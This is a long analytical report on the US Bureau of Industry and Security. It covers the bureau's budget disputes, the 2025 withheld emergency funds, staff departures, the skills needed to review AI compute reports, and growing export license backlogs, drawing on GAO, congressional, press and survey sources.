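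A year later, the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations supported her on resources. After the subcommittee investigated how American chips kept reaching Russian weapons makers, the staff reported in December 2024 that BIS lacked the resources to enforce its controls and relied too heavily on chip companies to comply voluntarily. They also described the bureau's budget as essentially flat since 2010 after inflation, which is hard to reconcile with GAO's 52% figure. The different starting years explain part of the gap. OICTS may explain more, since it received more than half of the new positions in GAO's count and does no export control work.

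More money alone would not end BIS's reliance on companies for information. BIS already had the power to demand records and fine firms, and it could have used that power more often by doing less of its other work. Reports about computing power raise the same problem because they also come from companies.

Republican critics thought the bureau's policy was a bigger problem than its budget. In December 2023 the House Foreign Affairs Committee, then chaired by Republican Michael McCaul, published a review that faulted BIS for approving too many exports of sensitive technology to China. On this view, a larger budget under the old policy would mostly have produced faster approvals. Kessler made a similar criticism to the same committee in 2026, describing Biden-era licensing as rubber-stamping and the era's penalties as "anemic".

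The Republican argument is a good one about licensing, because an officer working under a permissive policy will approve an application however much time there is to read it. The argument is much weaker about enforcement, because a stricter policy gives more buyers a reason to evade the controls and so needs more investigators to have the same effect.

The spending bills suggest that policy mattered more to House Republicans than the bureau's workload did. In July 2024, under a Republican majority and with President Biden in office, the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting the bureau's budget to $186.7 million. About a year later, the same committee, still under Republican control, backed the Trump administration's full $303 million request. Loyalty to a President of the same party could also explain the change, and the bills alone are not enough to separate the two motives.

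### The $20 million withheld in 2025

In March 2025 the administration blocked $20 million that Congress had already approved for the bureau. The dispute went back to June 2023, when negotiators agreed to cap federal spending but also agreed that Congress would label some routine spending as emergency money, which does not count against the caps. In 2024, $20 million of the bureau's $191 million had that label, and the full-year continuing resolution kept the arrangement for 2025.

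Money with this label becomes available only if the President also designates it as an emergency requirement. On March 24, 2025, President Trump designated 16 appropriations and refused to designate 11 others worth nearly $3 billion. None of the 16 was for BIS. In the White House's *Presidential Designation of Funding as an Emergency Requirement* (2025), he said the refused items were improper results of the 2023 side deal and did not meet real emergencies. Russell Vought, the budget director, attached a list of approved accounts without explaining why each qualified.

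Those who objected relied largely on the word "all". The Congressional Research Service explains that the law releases the money if the President designates "all such amounts". Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, read this to mean that a President must accept everything or nothing. *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*, an April 2, 2025 article in the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter, reports that Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, joined the Democrat Patty Murray in challenging the partial designation.

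Collins and Murray were defending Congress's control over spending, and their objection applied to all 11 refused items, so it is only weak evidence that Republican senators wanted a larger BIS. Even under their reading of the law, which required the President to take all of the emergency package or none, he could have refused the whole package, a net $12.4 billion, and the bureau would have lost the same $20 million.

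Six Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, led by Elizabeth Warren, made the argument about BIS itself in a letter of March 26, 2025 (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). They pointed out that the administration had added dozens of parties to the Entity List that same week, increasing the bureau's work while cutting its money. They asked for any analysis of the cut's effects that officials had done beforehand. The letter gives the cut as 12%, which is $20 million as a share of the $171 million that remained. It was 10.5% of the full $191 million.

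Outside groups also objected, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, a technology policy advocacy group, according to Axios' *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts* (2025).

By May the administration was requesting a 2026 budget for the bureau that was 59% above the amount Congress had enacted for 2025, and 77% above what remained after the administration withheld part of that amount, as calculated in Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). The request also dropped the emergency label, so a later President could not withhold part of the money in the same way.

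Support for a larger bureau now crosses party lines. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, defended the 2026 increase in *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* while the administration was cutting many other agencies (the bureau's own tables put the increase at $112 million). In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to congressional appropriators again, this time to commend President Trump's request for 2027. Supporters now disagree mainly about how much to add.

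### Where the new money would go

Most of the increase requested for 2027 would go to investigations by Export Enforcement. According to Kessler, the request would raise that office's budget from $122 million to $301 million, and the additional $179 million is 83% of the bureau's total requested increase. Export Administration would get $11.7 million more for engineers and other technical specialists and $20 million more for Section 232 investigations, which examine whether imports threaten national security and can lead to tariffs. OICTS would get no increase. Kessler did not itemize the remaining amount, about $4 million.

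The 2026 increase also went mostly to enforcement, which received about $36 million of the $44 million that Congress added. Enforcement funding rose from about $86 million in 2024 to $122 million in 2026, and its share of the bureau's budget rose from 45% to 52%. Under the 2027 request, that share would reach 67%. Kessler told the committee that the enforcement unit ought to be "orders of magnitude larger", and the request would make it about two and a half times as large.

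This pattern suits some compute reports much better than others. License applications under the November rule go to Export Administration, but little of the new money is meant for processing them. The specialists in the request would work on enforcement cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) sets their number at about one for every five agents, without considering how many applications or filings to expect. BIS could lend some of these specialists to licensing before the February 17 deadline for existing data centers, but that would delay the criminal cases.

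Export Administration, which handles licensing, also does the bureau's tariff work. It has opened more than a dozen Section 232 investigations in President Trump's second term, and the White House and industry watch them closely. The extra $20 million may help licensing indirectly if it keeps licensing staff from being moved to these investigations.

Kessler's breakdown sets aside no money specifically for exclusion notes. A note becomes useful when someone compares it with shipping records or visits the data center, and the enforcement increase would pay for both, including more officers stationed abroad. The increase would help less with reports from companies that rely on the exemption for recommender systems, because checking those reports takes engineers, who account for only a small part of the request.

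Cloud customer reports would do worst. The January 2024 proposal assigned them to OICTS. Kessler expects that office's workload to stay level because he thinks the rule on Chinese and Russian components in cars will become routine to administer, freeing the office to consider rules for other industries. That would leave it little capacity to handle yearly certifications from every US cloud provider. The 2026 budget request already combined promises of new rules on drones, telecom networks and data centers with level funding for the office. In March 2025 OICTS opened an online portal for filings under the car rule. A similar portal could probably receive cloud reports at modest cost, but the office would still need staff to read them.

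If a President revived quarterly training-run reports, they would come under the bureau's industrial surveys, which Export Administration runs. The 2027 request adds nothing for this work, but that matters less here than it does for cloud customers because BIS expected no more than about 60 such filings a year. A small team could read that many closely if it could be spared from other work.

Giving so much of the increase to enforcement would also move the bottleneck. In the invented example used earlier, analysts could keep up with 1,500 incoming reports a month and agents with 1,000. Doubling the agents' capacity would raise the limit only to 1,500, because matching names with other records would then be the slowest step. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg note that the request does include 57 positions for generating leads and prosecuting cases. Some of those people could do the matching, but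 it is unclear how many would.

### Would fines repay the spending?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has argued that new agents ultimately cost taxpayers nothing. In April 2026 he told House appropriators that agents stop offending companies and then bring in "way, way more revenue for the United States of America" through fines. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) puts the cost of the main hiring proposal at nearly $152 million for 290 agents and 23 support specialists. That is about $486,000 per position, presumably including equipment and other costs beyond salary.

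The strongest figure the Bureau of Industry and Security offers for this claim is that each special agent has generated an average of more than $3.3 million in penalties a year since 2012, nearly seven times the cost of a new position. But that average depends heavily on a few very large cases, including $1.19 billion in penalties against the Chinese telecom company ZTE. At the average rate, about 150 agents would generate some $495 million in penalties a year. The actual totals were $16 million in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, or about $107,000 and $2.2 million per agent. Penalties per agent were less than a quarter of the cost of a new position in 2024 and more than four times that cost in 2025.

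The fines that the next 290 agents would bring in are harder to estimate. BIS argues that its field agents carry more than twice as many cases as FBI and Homeland Security agents who do similar work, and that violations go unpunished as a result. If so, more agents should find more cases that end in penalties. But the bureau has probably already pursued many of the largest cases it knew about, because those are the easiest to justify. And if enforcement deters violations, as it is supposed to, it will eventually produce fewer fines. The claim may well hold over a decade that includes another case like ZTE, but it is a poor basis for any single year's budget.

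Even if the fines exceed the cost, BIS does not appear to get the money. Federal law generally requires officials to deposit money they receive for the government in the Treasury unless another law provides otherwise, and most criminal fines go to a fund for crime victims. The appropriation text in the 2026 request lets the bureau keep payments for materials and services it provides, but it does not mention fines. A record year for penalties therefore helps the bureau's budget only by strengthening its case before Congress.

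Other agencies in the same bill, including the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, collect fees. Fees cover the whole cost of the Patent and Trademark Office, $4.96 billion in 2026, so a rise in patent applications brings in money to examine them. The Export Control Reform Act forbids BIS to charge for license applications, so if a new rule doubles the number of filings, the bureau's funding stays the same until Congress changes it.

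Judging enforcement by its revenue could also influence which compute cases the bureau pursues. A large American cloud company that fails to file a required report has money, lawyers and a reputation to protect, so it is likely to settle. A shell company that rents chips for a forbidden customer may have no assets in the United States, so a case against it is less likely to bring in a fine, even though it matters more for national security.

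## Staff numbers, turnover and skills

An appropriation pays for positions, but a position can stay empty for months, so BIS has fewer employees than funded positions. Only some of those employees could take on a new task such as reading compute reports. Budget documents also use the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person's full-time work for a year. Two people who each work full time for six months add up to one FTE.

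### Positions and people through 2024

The most careful count of the bureau's staff is in GAO's audit, which ran from February 2024 to June 2025 and was requested by Senator Charles Schumer. GAO took the number of funded positions from a decade of budget submissions, compared it with the bureau's data, and resolved the differences with bureau officials. The number of people at work is the number of funded positions minus the vacancies GAO found.

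| Part of the bureau | Funded, fiscal 2013 | Funded, fiscal 2024 | Vacant, end of fiscal 2024 | Filled, end of fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export Administration | 217 | 218 | 14 | 204 |
| Export Enforcement | 171 | 247 | 19 | 228 |
| OICTS | None | 104 | 18 | 86 |
| Other management | 15 | 16 | 1 | 15 |
| Whole bureau | 403 | 585 | 52 | 533 |

OICTS received 104 of the 182 new positions, and Export Enforcement grew by 44%. Export Administration gained one position in eleven years.

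BIS's licensing work grew much faster than its staff. License applications processed rose from 24,782 in 2013 to 37,943 in 2023, or from about 114 to 174 per Export Administration position. This comparison somewhat overstates the added burden, because some other work shrank. Requests to classify items fell by a third, and requests about which agency controls an item fell by 84%. But additions to the Entity List rose from 185 to 465.

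### No bureau-wide workforce plan since 2016

These ratios do not show how many people BIS needs, and the bureau has no current workforce plan that would. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advises agencies to plan their workforce two or three years ahead. Such a plan starts with employees' tasks, how often they do them and how long each takes. For example, if licensing officers spent five hours on each of the 37,943 applications in 2023, they would have needed about 190,000 hours, or about 105 people working 1,800 hours a year. GAO found that BIS's workload measures include the number of applications but not the hours or staff they require.

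In June 2016 BIS completed an assessment of its tasks and the time they took, which recommended staffing for fiscal 2018 through 2022. GAO found no mention of the assessment in the budget requests for those years, and officials could not explain what had happened to it because the employees who had worked on it had left. In 2021 the consulting firm Deloitte estimated the workload and staffing of OICTS, but not those of the two larger parts of the bureau.

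In a new assessment for BIS in March 2024, Commerce's policy office called for more enforcement staff and technical experts. Officials told GAO they had used a staffing model to calculate the proposed staff numbers. GAO asked for the analysis, but the material it received did not include the model. GAO left the proposed numbers out of its audit because BIS called them highly preliminary.

The officials said they planned one year at a time because budgets were too volatile to forecast further. They also said that legal limits on spending often made them cut their requests well below what they wanted. Both are good reasons to expect less money than a plan would call for, but weaker reasons for not having a plan, since managers who know how long each task takes can better decide what to drop when money falls short.

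Commerce agreed with GAO's recommendation to write a long-term workforce plan, but it is unclear whether BIS has written one. Commerce's agreement is weak evidence that it has, as the department's response to the recommendation on access to licensing information showed. Without a plan, BIS has no sound way to calculate how many staff a new reporting rule would require.

### Departures since January 2025

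The first to leave were among the most experienced staff. Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses*, from early 2025, names three senior career officials who had left or were about to leave. Matt Borman, the bureau's longtime expert on its regulations, had led the writing of the 2022 controls on Russia, according to a former colleague. Eileen Albanese had directed the Office of National Security Controls and Karen NiesVogel the Office of Exporter Services, though NiesVogel had long planned to retire. According to a 2025 newsletter article on the law firm Gibson Dunn's website, most of the senior leadership took forced "early retirement" in the administration's first two months. Kessler reportedly warned the remaining staff that further cuts were possible.

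The bureau's headcount had fallen by 101 employees, or 19%, since 2024, according to OPM personnel data cited in a 2026 Bloomberg News article, republished by Transport Topics as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Bloomberg's own count, based on interviews and changes to LinkedIn profiles and the agency's website, covers only Export Administration, where nearly a fifth of 218 employees had left.

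The OPM figure is a net fall in headcount, so more than 101 people must have left if BIS hired anyone. Bloomberg counted departures without subtracting replacements. Its count could miss people who have no online profile, and its starting figure of 218 matches the number of funded positions, some of which were vacant. Still, the two sources show losses of similar size, and the OPM figure fits GAO's audit. If a fall of 101 was 19% of staff, BIS started with about 530 employees, close to the 533 filled positions at the end of fiscal 2024. It would then have had about 430 employees in spring 2026.

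Of the 12 most senior roles in Export Administration, 10 had changed hands since the start of 2025, some more than once. At least 13 officials at the level of division director or above had left, retired or lost their jobs, including the director responsible for semiconductor licensing. Nine of the 13 had worked at BIS for a decade or more. People familiar with the changes also told Bloomberg that at least 15 licensing officers were gone and that an office for working with allies on export controls had no staff.

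OICTS may have lost the largest share of its staff. An anonymous source told Bloomberg that about half of its roughly 85 employees had left or been pushed out, including its director and deputy director. GAO's count of 86 filled positions supports the starting number, but the reported loss comes only from that source. If the source is right, about 43 people remained in the office that would have received the yearly cloud certifications under the January 2024 proposal. Kessler's 2027 request for level funding would not by itself prevent OICTS from recovering, because the office could refill its empty positions without an increase.

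#### The leadership's account and its critics

The bureau's leaders say its priorities are changing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) called for a "leaner organization" in Export Administration, with fewer unnecessary license requirements and more attention to the riskiest transactions. Kessler has concentrated on enforcement, and told Congress that enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. A White House spokesman told Bloomberg that BIS was taking a "nimble and hands-on approach" after years of rubber-stamped decisions. A person familiar with the bureau's operations said that many of those who left were disgruntled employees who did not want to change how they worked, and that BIS aimed to add 100 staff by July 2026.

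Critics say the bureau has lost knowledge it cannot quickly replace. Meghan Harris, who held senior positions at BIS and the National Security Council in the first Trump administration, said in early 2025 that the bureau's expert rule writers would be hard to replace and that losing them would slow its work. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, blamed much of the bureau's dysfunction on its leadership's "baseless distrust" of career staff.

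The lawyers Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, see some advantages for exporters. They expect simpler rules, by choice or necessity, and new officials who are more willing to reconsider what the government controls. Simpler rules could also help the bureau's staff, who could apply them faster. But Timura and Toussaint warn that these rules may cover far more transactions, which would mean more filings to review.

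The leadership is right that a bureau has less licensing work if it requires fewer licenses, but that argument does not extend easily to computing power, where the November 2026 rule added license requirements and filings. More enforcement agents also do not make up for the loss of a semiconductor licensing director, because they do different jobs. Licensing slowed during the same period, although staff losses were one of several possible causes.

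The official figures in these accounts don't separate departures from new hires. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Commerce how many employees had left BIS since January 20, 2025, how many of their positions it was eliminating, and how many it had refilled. In her letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she requested answers by August 12, but it is unclear whether the bureau replied. She also mentioned a loss of roughly 20% of staff across the whole Commerce Department.

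Many other federal agencies also lost staff in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Probationary Workers Left Federal Jobs at Higher Rate, GAO Finds* (2026) reports that 15% of all employees at 11 agencies left that year. That figure is only loosely comparable with the bureau's 19%, because it counts everyone who left in one year, while the 19% is a net loss over a longer period. The figures still suggest that BIS shrank more than those agencies, since hiring would have offset some of their departures.

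### What the 2027 request would add

The fiscal 2027 request includes 1,077 positions. Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* describes these as additions to the current staff. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) report that the bureau is seeking "$450 million and 1,077 positions", which could mean either additional positions or the total.

It is a total. The budget appendix that the White House (2026) sent to Congress estimates 1,051 FTEs for the whole bureau in 2027, compared with an estimated 629 in 2026 and an actual 497 in 2025. The bureau could not add 1,077 positions and end up with work equal to only 1,051 full-time employees. The increases described in the request also add up to a much smaller number:

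| Requested increase for 2027 | Positions |
|---|---|
| Export enforcement agents | 290 |
| Enforcement support specialists | 23 |
| Staff to generate leads and prosecute cases | 57 |
| Engineers and technical experts in Export Administration | 38 |
| Staff for Section 232 tariff investigations | 40 |
| Total | 448 |

Subtracting 448 from 1,077 leaves 629, which matches the White House's estimate of 2026 FTEs. Kessler told Congress that the request would raise Export Enforcement from 299 positions to 669. That increase of 370 also matches the sum of the first three rows.

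Kessler also said that the number of enforcement officials overseas would rise from 25 to 65. The 40 additional officials must already be among the 370 positions, or the total would be too high. They are probably part of the 290 agents rather than additional to them, since Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026) says both groups share a single budget line of $151.9 million.

If BIS has 629 funded positions in 2026 and 299 of them are in enforcement, 330 remain for licensing, rule writing, OICTS and management. That is eight fewer than in 2024, despite the 23% budget increase for 2026. The 2027 request would add 78 positions to this group, all for enforcement support or tariff work.

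With about 430 employees and 629 funded positions in spring 2026, BIS would have had about 200 vacancies. That is nearly a third of its positions, compared with 9% at the end of fiscal 2024. Part of the gap existed because Congress had provided the new money only in January. Hiring 100 more people by July would have brought the bureau back to about its 2024 headcount. It would then have to double its staff to fill 1,077 positions.

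### The skills that compute reports need

More employees will help with compute reports only if some of them understand how companies train AI models. If a customer rents 2,048 H100 chips for 60 days and runs them at 40% of their theoretical speed, the chips perform about 4 × 10^24 operations, roughly what DeepSeek needed to train V3. A reviewer who can do that calculation has reason to ask why a customer that claims to be testing a shopping app needs so much computing power.

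Data-center networking requires different expertise. The November 2026 rule counts "linked data centers" together, so a reviewer has to judge from a description of cables and software whether two buildings work as one. Tracing corporate ownership requires an investigator, who may have to follow a Singapore company through several countries' registries, some of them in Chinese, to find the headquarters of its ultimate parent. A data analyst has to combine the filings, recognize the same customer under different spellings, and notice when many small rentals add up to a large one.

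BIS's budget tables list positions by office, with almost no information about skills. The nearest figure is in the 2026 budget request, where BIS reported that Export Administration had 33 technical staff. They determined whether particular items needed a license, in support of about 150 criminal investigators. BIS processed 3,411 such determinations in 2023, or about 100 for each of the 33. In the request, BIS described the additional specialists it wanted as engineers, chemists and biologists, so probably only some of the existing 33 know much about computing.

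The 2027 request would leave each agent with less technical support. BIS had about one technical specialist for every five agents in 2025, but it now proposes 38 specialists for 290 new agents, or about one for every eight. Enforcement cases would also leave the specialists little time for compute reports.

Two former senior officials told Export Compliance Daily in early 2025 that the bureau was already "one employee deep" in many areas of technology. They said this before many of the departures that Bloomberg later counted. In a field with only one expert, a resignation or a long vacation can leave nobody able to judge a filing.

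Ownership research skills are probably less scarce. The Office of Enforcement Analysis already does this research, and Sheppard Mullin reports that the 57 positions for leads and cases would go to that office. OICTS also analyzes hardware, software and intelligence about foreign suppliers, so its remaining staff may have some of the skills needed for cloud customer reports.

The number of people free to do the work is smaller than any of these totals. Export Administration had 204 filled positions at the end of fiscal 2024. If nearly a fifth of its 218 listed employees have left, at least 160 of the earlier staff remained in spring 2026, along with any replacements. Besides licensing and rule writing, the staff run tariff investigations, review foreign investments, survey defense industries and help companies comply with arms treaties. Probably only a handful could judge a report on a large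 training run, and they are likely the same people who review license applications for AI chips.

### Pay and hiring time

BIS pays well by most standards, but not by the AI industry's. The White House's figures imply average pay of about $159,000 per full-time equivalent in 2025 and about the same in the 2027 request. The main federal pay scale ends just below $200,000, even in expensive cities. AI companies often pay experienced machine-learning engineers several times that, so BIS has to rely on candidates who want public service, stable work or experience that will be valuable later. Pay is less of an obstacle to hiring ownership researchers and data analysts, whose private-sector salaries are closer to the government's.

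Hiring is also slow. Federal agencies have recently taken about 100 days on average to fill a job, and a security clearance can add months. An analyst would need a clearance to compare compute reports with the bureau's classified background reports. New agents usually need about twelve weeks of basic training as well. Even experienced recruits then have to learn the export regulations. Trade lawyer Reid Whitten told Export Compliance Daily that this takes time for anyone who has not worked with the regulations directly. If BIS started recruiting an engineer when the 2026 money arrived in January, that engineer might not have been fully useful until around the end of the year.

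Congress and OPM have shortened this process before. A 2022 law on aid to Ukraine let BIS appoint temporary staff outside the usual competitive hiring rules, and the bureau created 57 temporary positions. It later made 56 of them permanent through OPM's direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip some of the normal steps. Of those 56, 30 were in Export Administration and 26 in Export Enforcement. A similar authority for computing specialists would speed up hiring but would not change what BIS can pay them.

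In a separate review, GAO noted that the administration's 2025 hiring restrictions still let agencies hire for certain positions related to national security and public safety. Enforcement agents easily fit that description, and BIS could make a good case for engineers who review chip exports. Keeping recruits may be harder, because employees who were new to their jobs left the 11 agencies in GAO's June 2026 study at a rate of 19%, compared with 15% for all employees.

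BIS could also buy or borrow expertise. The 2027 request would raise its spending on miscellaneous services from outside the government from $29 million to $62 million, and its purchases from other federal agencies from $52 million to $107 million. The White House's tables do not show what the money would buy, and much of it may go to computer systems and support for the new agents. But an agreement with one of the Energy Department's national laboratories, which run some of the world's largest computers, could give BIS access to people who understand big clusters without recruiting them. Private contractors would be harder to use, because a company reporting its training plans would not want them read by a consultant who also works for its competitors.

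## License processing times and backlogs

The effects of losing staff should be clearest in licensing, because BIS counts the license applications it decides and publishes how long they take. Licensing is therefore the best available test of how well the bureau handles the files it receives, though it probably overstates the bureau's performance because applicants press for an answer.

### How BIS reviews an application

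Exporters apply for licenses online. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, which sets out the licensing procedure in the export regulations, gives the bureau nine days for a first review after it registers an application in its licensing system. A licensing officer checks that the applicant has classified the item correctly and sent the necessary documents. The officer can then ask for more information, return the application if the export needs no license, decide the case, or refer it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State.

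Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that wants a denial must cite a legal basis for it. A department that sends no properly supported recommendation in time counts as having no objection. When the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, whose chair decides it. A department that still objects can appeal to two higher committees, which decide by majority vote, and finally to the President.

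| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First review by BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations from other departments | 30 | 39 |
| Decision by the chair of the Operating Committee | 14 | 53 |
| Time to appeal | 5 | 58 |
| Vote of the Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 11 | 69 |
| Time to appeal | 5 | 74 |
| Vote of the Export Administration Review Board | 11 | 85 |
| Time to appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

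BIS must resolve every license application or refer it to the President within 90 days. The deadlines for the separate stages add up to exactly 90 days, including the time to escalate a dispute as far as the President. An application that nobody disputes should be ready for a decision after about 39 days.

Few applications cause a dispute. In fiscal 2023 the Operating Committee reviewed 614 cases, or 1.6% of the total, and 45 of them went on to the next committee, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. Officials in other departments told GAO that they had at times recommended denial only because BIS shares more material once a case is in dispute. They acknowledged that this can waste staff time and slow the case down.

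The 90-day limit excludes time when the applicant is answering questions or negotiating conditions, when BIS is consulting a foreign government under certain agreements, and when a required notice period to Congress is running. It also excludes time spent checking the buyer abroad, provided officials request the check and report its results promptly. An applicant can therefore wait much longer than 90 days without BIS breaking the rule. The exceptions do not include a policy review by the bureau's own leaders.

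The rule is also hard to enforce. BIS can go ahead without the Defense Department if the department misses its deadline, but an applicant does not automatically get a license when BIS misses the 90-day deadline. The Export Control Reform Act sets a stricter goal of 30 days for most applications, but the Secretary of Commerce only has to make "best efforts" to meet it.

### What the official figures show

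| Period | Applications processed | Average processing time |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | 37,943 | 38 days |
| Calendar 2024 | No annual report as of July 2026 | 60 days |
| Calendar 2025 | About 30,500 | 62 days |

The Bureau of Industry and Security processed about 20% fewer applications in 2025 than in fiscal 2023, and the average application took 63% longer. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, which reports licensing by calendar year. The periods compared therefore don't match exactly, but the change is too large for that to matter much.

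Critics of the bureau's current leaders usually compare 2025 with 2023, as Senator Warren did in the July 2026 letter that the Senate Banking Committee published. That comparison leaves out 2024, when the average had already reached 60 days. By this measure, nearly all of the slowdown happened before President Trump returned to office. BIS points out that 62 days is well below the 90-day limit. But the limit applies to each application, and thousands could have taken longer than 90 days even with an average of 62.

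The average also covers very different kinds of cases. About half of the applications in fiscal 2023 were for less sensitive military items, spacecraft and firearms, which BIS took over from the State Department. BIS approved 92% of applications for the main group of military items, compared with 85% of all applications. It returned 13% of all applications without action and denied 2%. Applications involving China were already slower in fiscal 2022, taking about 77 days on average compared with about 40 days for all cases, according to testimony by Alan Estevez, who led BIS under President Biden, quoted in the South China Morning Post.

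#### How many applications are open at once

A result from the mathematics of queues, called Little's law, gives a rough estimate of the number of applications open at any time:

cases in process = cases arriving per day × average days in process

BIS processed 37,943 license applications in fiscal 2023, or about 104 a day. At 38 days each, about 3,950 were open at any one time. In 2025 it processed 30,500, or about 84 a day, and at 62 days each, about 5,180 were open. The number of open applications therefore rose by about 31%, even though BIS processed fewer.

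The estimate assumes that BIS received applications at the same rate it decided them, because BIS publishes only the number it processed. It also assumes that the published averages cover the whole wait. If BIS leaves out days when the clock was stopped, more applications were open than the estimate suggests.

The assumption about balance probably did not hold in 2025. In the Bloomberg article that Transport Topics republished, two people familiar with the data said that the number of processed licenses fell by roughly 25% that year. A third person, who defended the bureau, said that the number of applications fell by 15%. If both figures are right, and BIS received and processed about 40,700 applications in 2024, then it received about 34,600 in 2025 and processed about 30,500. The backlog would have grown by about 4,000 that year. This calculation depends on anonymous sources, but it suggests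 that 5,180 is too low for the end of 2025.

The published average would not reveal such a buildup, because it includes an application only once BIS has decided it. Suppose 100 applications arrive, and BIS decides 90 of them in 30 days and holds the other ten. The average is 30 days, however long the ten have been waiting. If BIS decides those ten after 400 days, the average for all 100 rises to 67 days. Clearing the difficult cases therefore raises the published average, even though it shrinks the backlog.

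#### A slower queue

BIS also handles classification requests, which are closer to compute reports than license applications are. Exporters file them when they are unsure how the regulations classify a product. The regulations give BIS 14 days to answer, but in fiscal 2023 it took 201 days on average, compared with 38 days for license applications. By Little's law, about 2,000 classification requests were open at once.

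Exporters can usually classify a product themselves and keep selling it, so a slow answer hurts them less than a slow license. That may explain the delay, but so might the difficult engineering questions that some classifications involve. Still, the gap between 14 days and 201 suggests that BIS may be slow to handle filings that do not hold up a sale, and compute reports seldom would.

### From the 2025 freeze to the delays of 2026

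In early February 2025, BIS began putting many new license applications on hold without announcing it publicly. Export Compliance Daily's sources said that a political appointee who seemed to have little experience with export controls was leading a review of applications and had asked to examine many of them. Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, knew of no earlier freeze on that scale, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions* (2025).

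BIS lifted and reinstated the pause several times that spring, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Export Control Agencies Still Issuing Subpoenas Despite Employee Departures* (2025). In June, a BIS official acknowledged that applications were taking longer than usual (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Still Discussing Replacement for AI Diffusion Seeing Lengthy Licensing Times*, 2025).

Marine Link's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025), a Reuters story, reported that thousands of applications were stalled by August. One US official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. Nvidia had said on July 14 that the government had promised licenses to export its H20 chip to China, but more than two weeks later BIS had issued none. The delays also affected less contentious trade. A Florida consultant reported slow approvals for sensors, radars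 and sonar going to Latin America. BIS was still issuing some licenses, especially for allied countries.

A 43-day government shutdown followed in the last quarter of the year. BIS cites it as a reason for the slow pace, and it could explain part of the delay. If licensing stopped completely, the roughly 5,200 applications already open were delayed by up to 43 days each, and the 3,600 or so that would normally arrive during that time were delayed by about half as much on average. Spread over the year's 30,500 decisions, these delays could have added up to ten days to the average processing time. Without the shutdown, the official figure for 2025 might have been better than the one for 2024. The shutdown cannot explain the backlog that Reuters described in August, because it began later.

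Delays continued in 2026. According to Bloomberg's sources, Kessler told staff in February that there was no pause and that the bureau's statistics showed no change in its rate of issuing licenses. Some staff groaned, the sources said. A person familiar with the bureau's operations called the accounts of the meeting false. Official average processing times barely changed from 2024 to 2025, but the bureau processed fewer applications.

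In April two members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the Democrat Gregory Meeks and the Republican Darrell Issa, introduced the *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026*. It would write a 90-day target into the Export Control Reform Act and make BIS explain to the applicant any delay of more than 120 days. The committee has passed the bill, according to the committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Passage of Democratic Export Control Bills*. Meeks blames the administration for the backlog. Issa praised BIS when he introduced the bill and said it would help the bureau give companies more certainty.

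### What exporters report

Two surveys in 2026 found much longer waits than the official average. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed exporters between January and March for its *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. Three trade associations for the chip and technology industries distributed the questionnaire, which asked about review times, business losses, foreign competitors and communication with BIS. It drew 31 substantive responses, nearly all from large companies and about two thirds from the semiconductor industry.

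Among respondents, 56% said their applications took more than 180 days on average, and 33% put the average at 300 days or more. Only 22% reported an average within the 90-day limit. Two thirds said waits had increased significantly over the past year, and 54% had lost business because of them. Some had hired law firms to find out the status of their applications, information that BIS used to give them routinely.

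The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China, ran a shorter survey in July. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) reports that this survey also had 31 respondents, with only 20 or 21 answering some questions. Two thirds had applications pending for at least three months, and 31% had applications pending for one to two years. Most said comparable applications had taken one to three months before the current administration. More than a third reported losses of at least tens of millions of dollars.

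Both samples are small, and the respondents chose to take part. A company that has waited a year for a license has more reason to fill in a questionnaire than one that got an answer in three weeks, and the associations have an interest in faster licensing. CSIS acknowledges these problems. Its percentages on review times are consistent with a total of 27 answers, and if that is the total, a single company changes a result by almost four percentage points. The Council's percentages on losses are consistent with a total of just 11 answers. Some companies may also have answered both surveys, so the second only weakly confirms the first.

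The official average and the surveys can both be accurate, if the surveys are read as describing only the companies that answered them. If one application in ten takes 240 days and the other nine take 42, the average is about 62 days. Chip companies selling to China may have many of the slow applications. The Council's figure for applications pending one to two years is the most useful of these results because it covers unfinished cases, which the official average leaves out.

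The Council also found that 30% of respondents said BIS follows its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent, while 47% said the same of other export control agencies. A general dislike of export controls would not explain that difference, but with so few respondents, it represents only a handful of companies.

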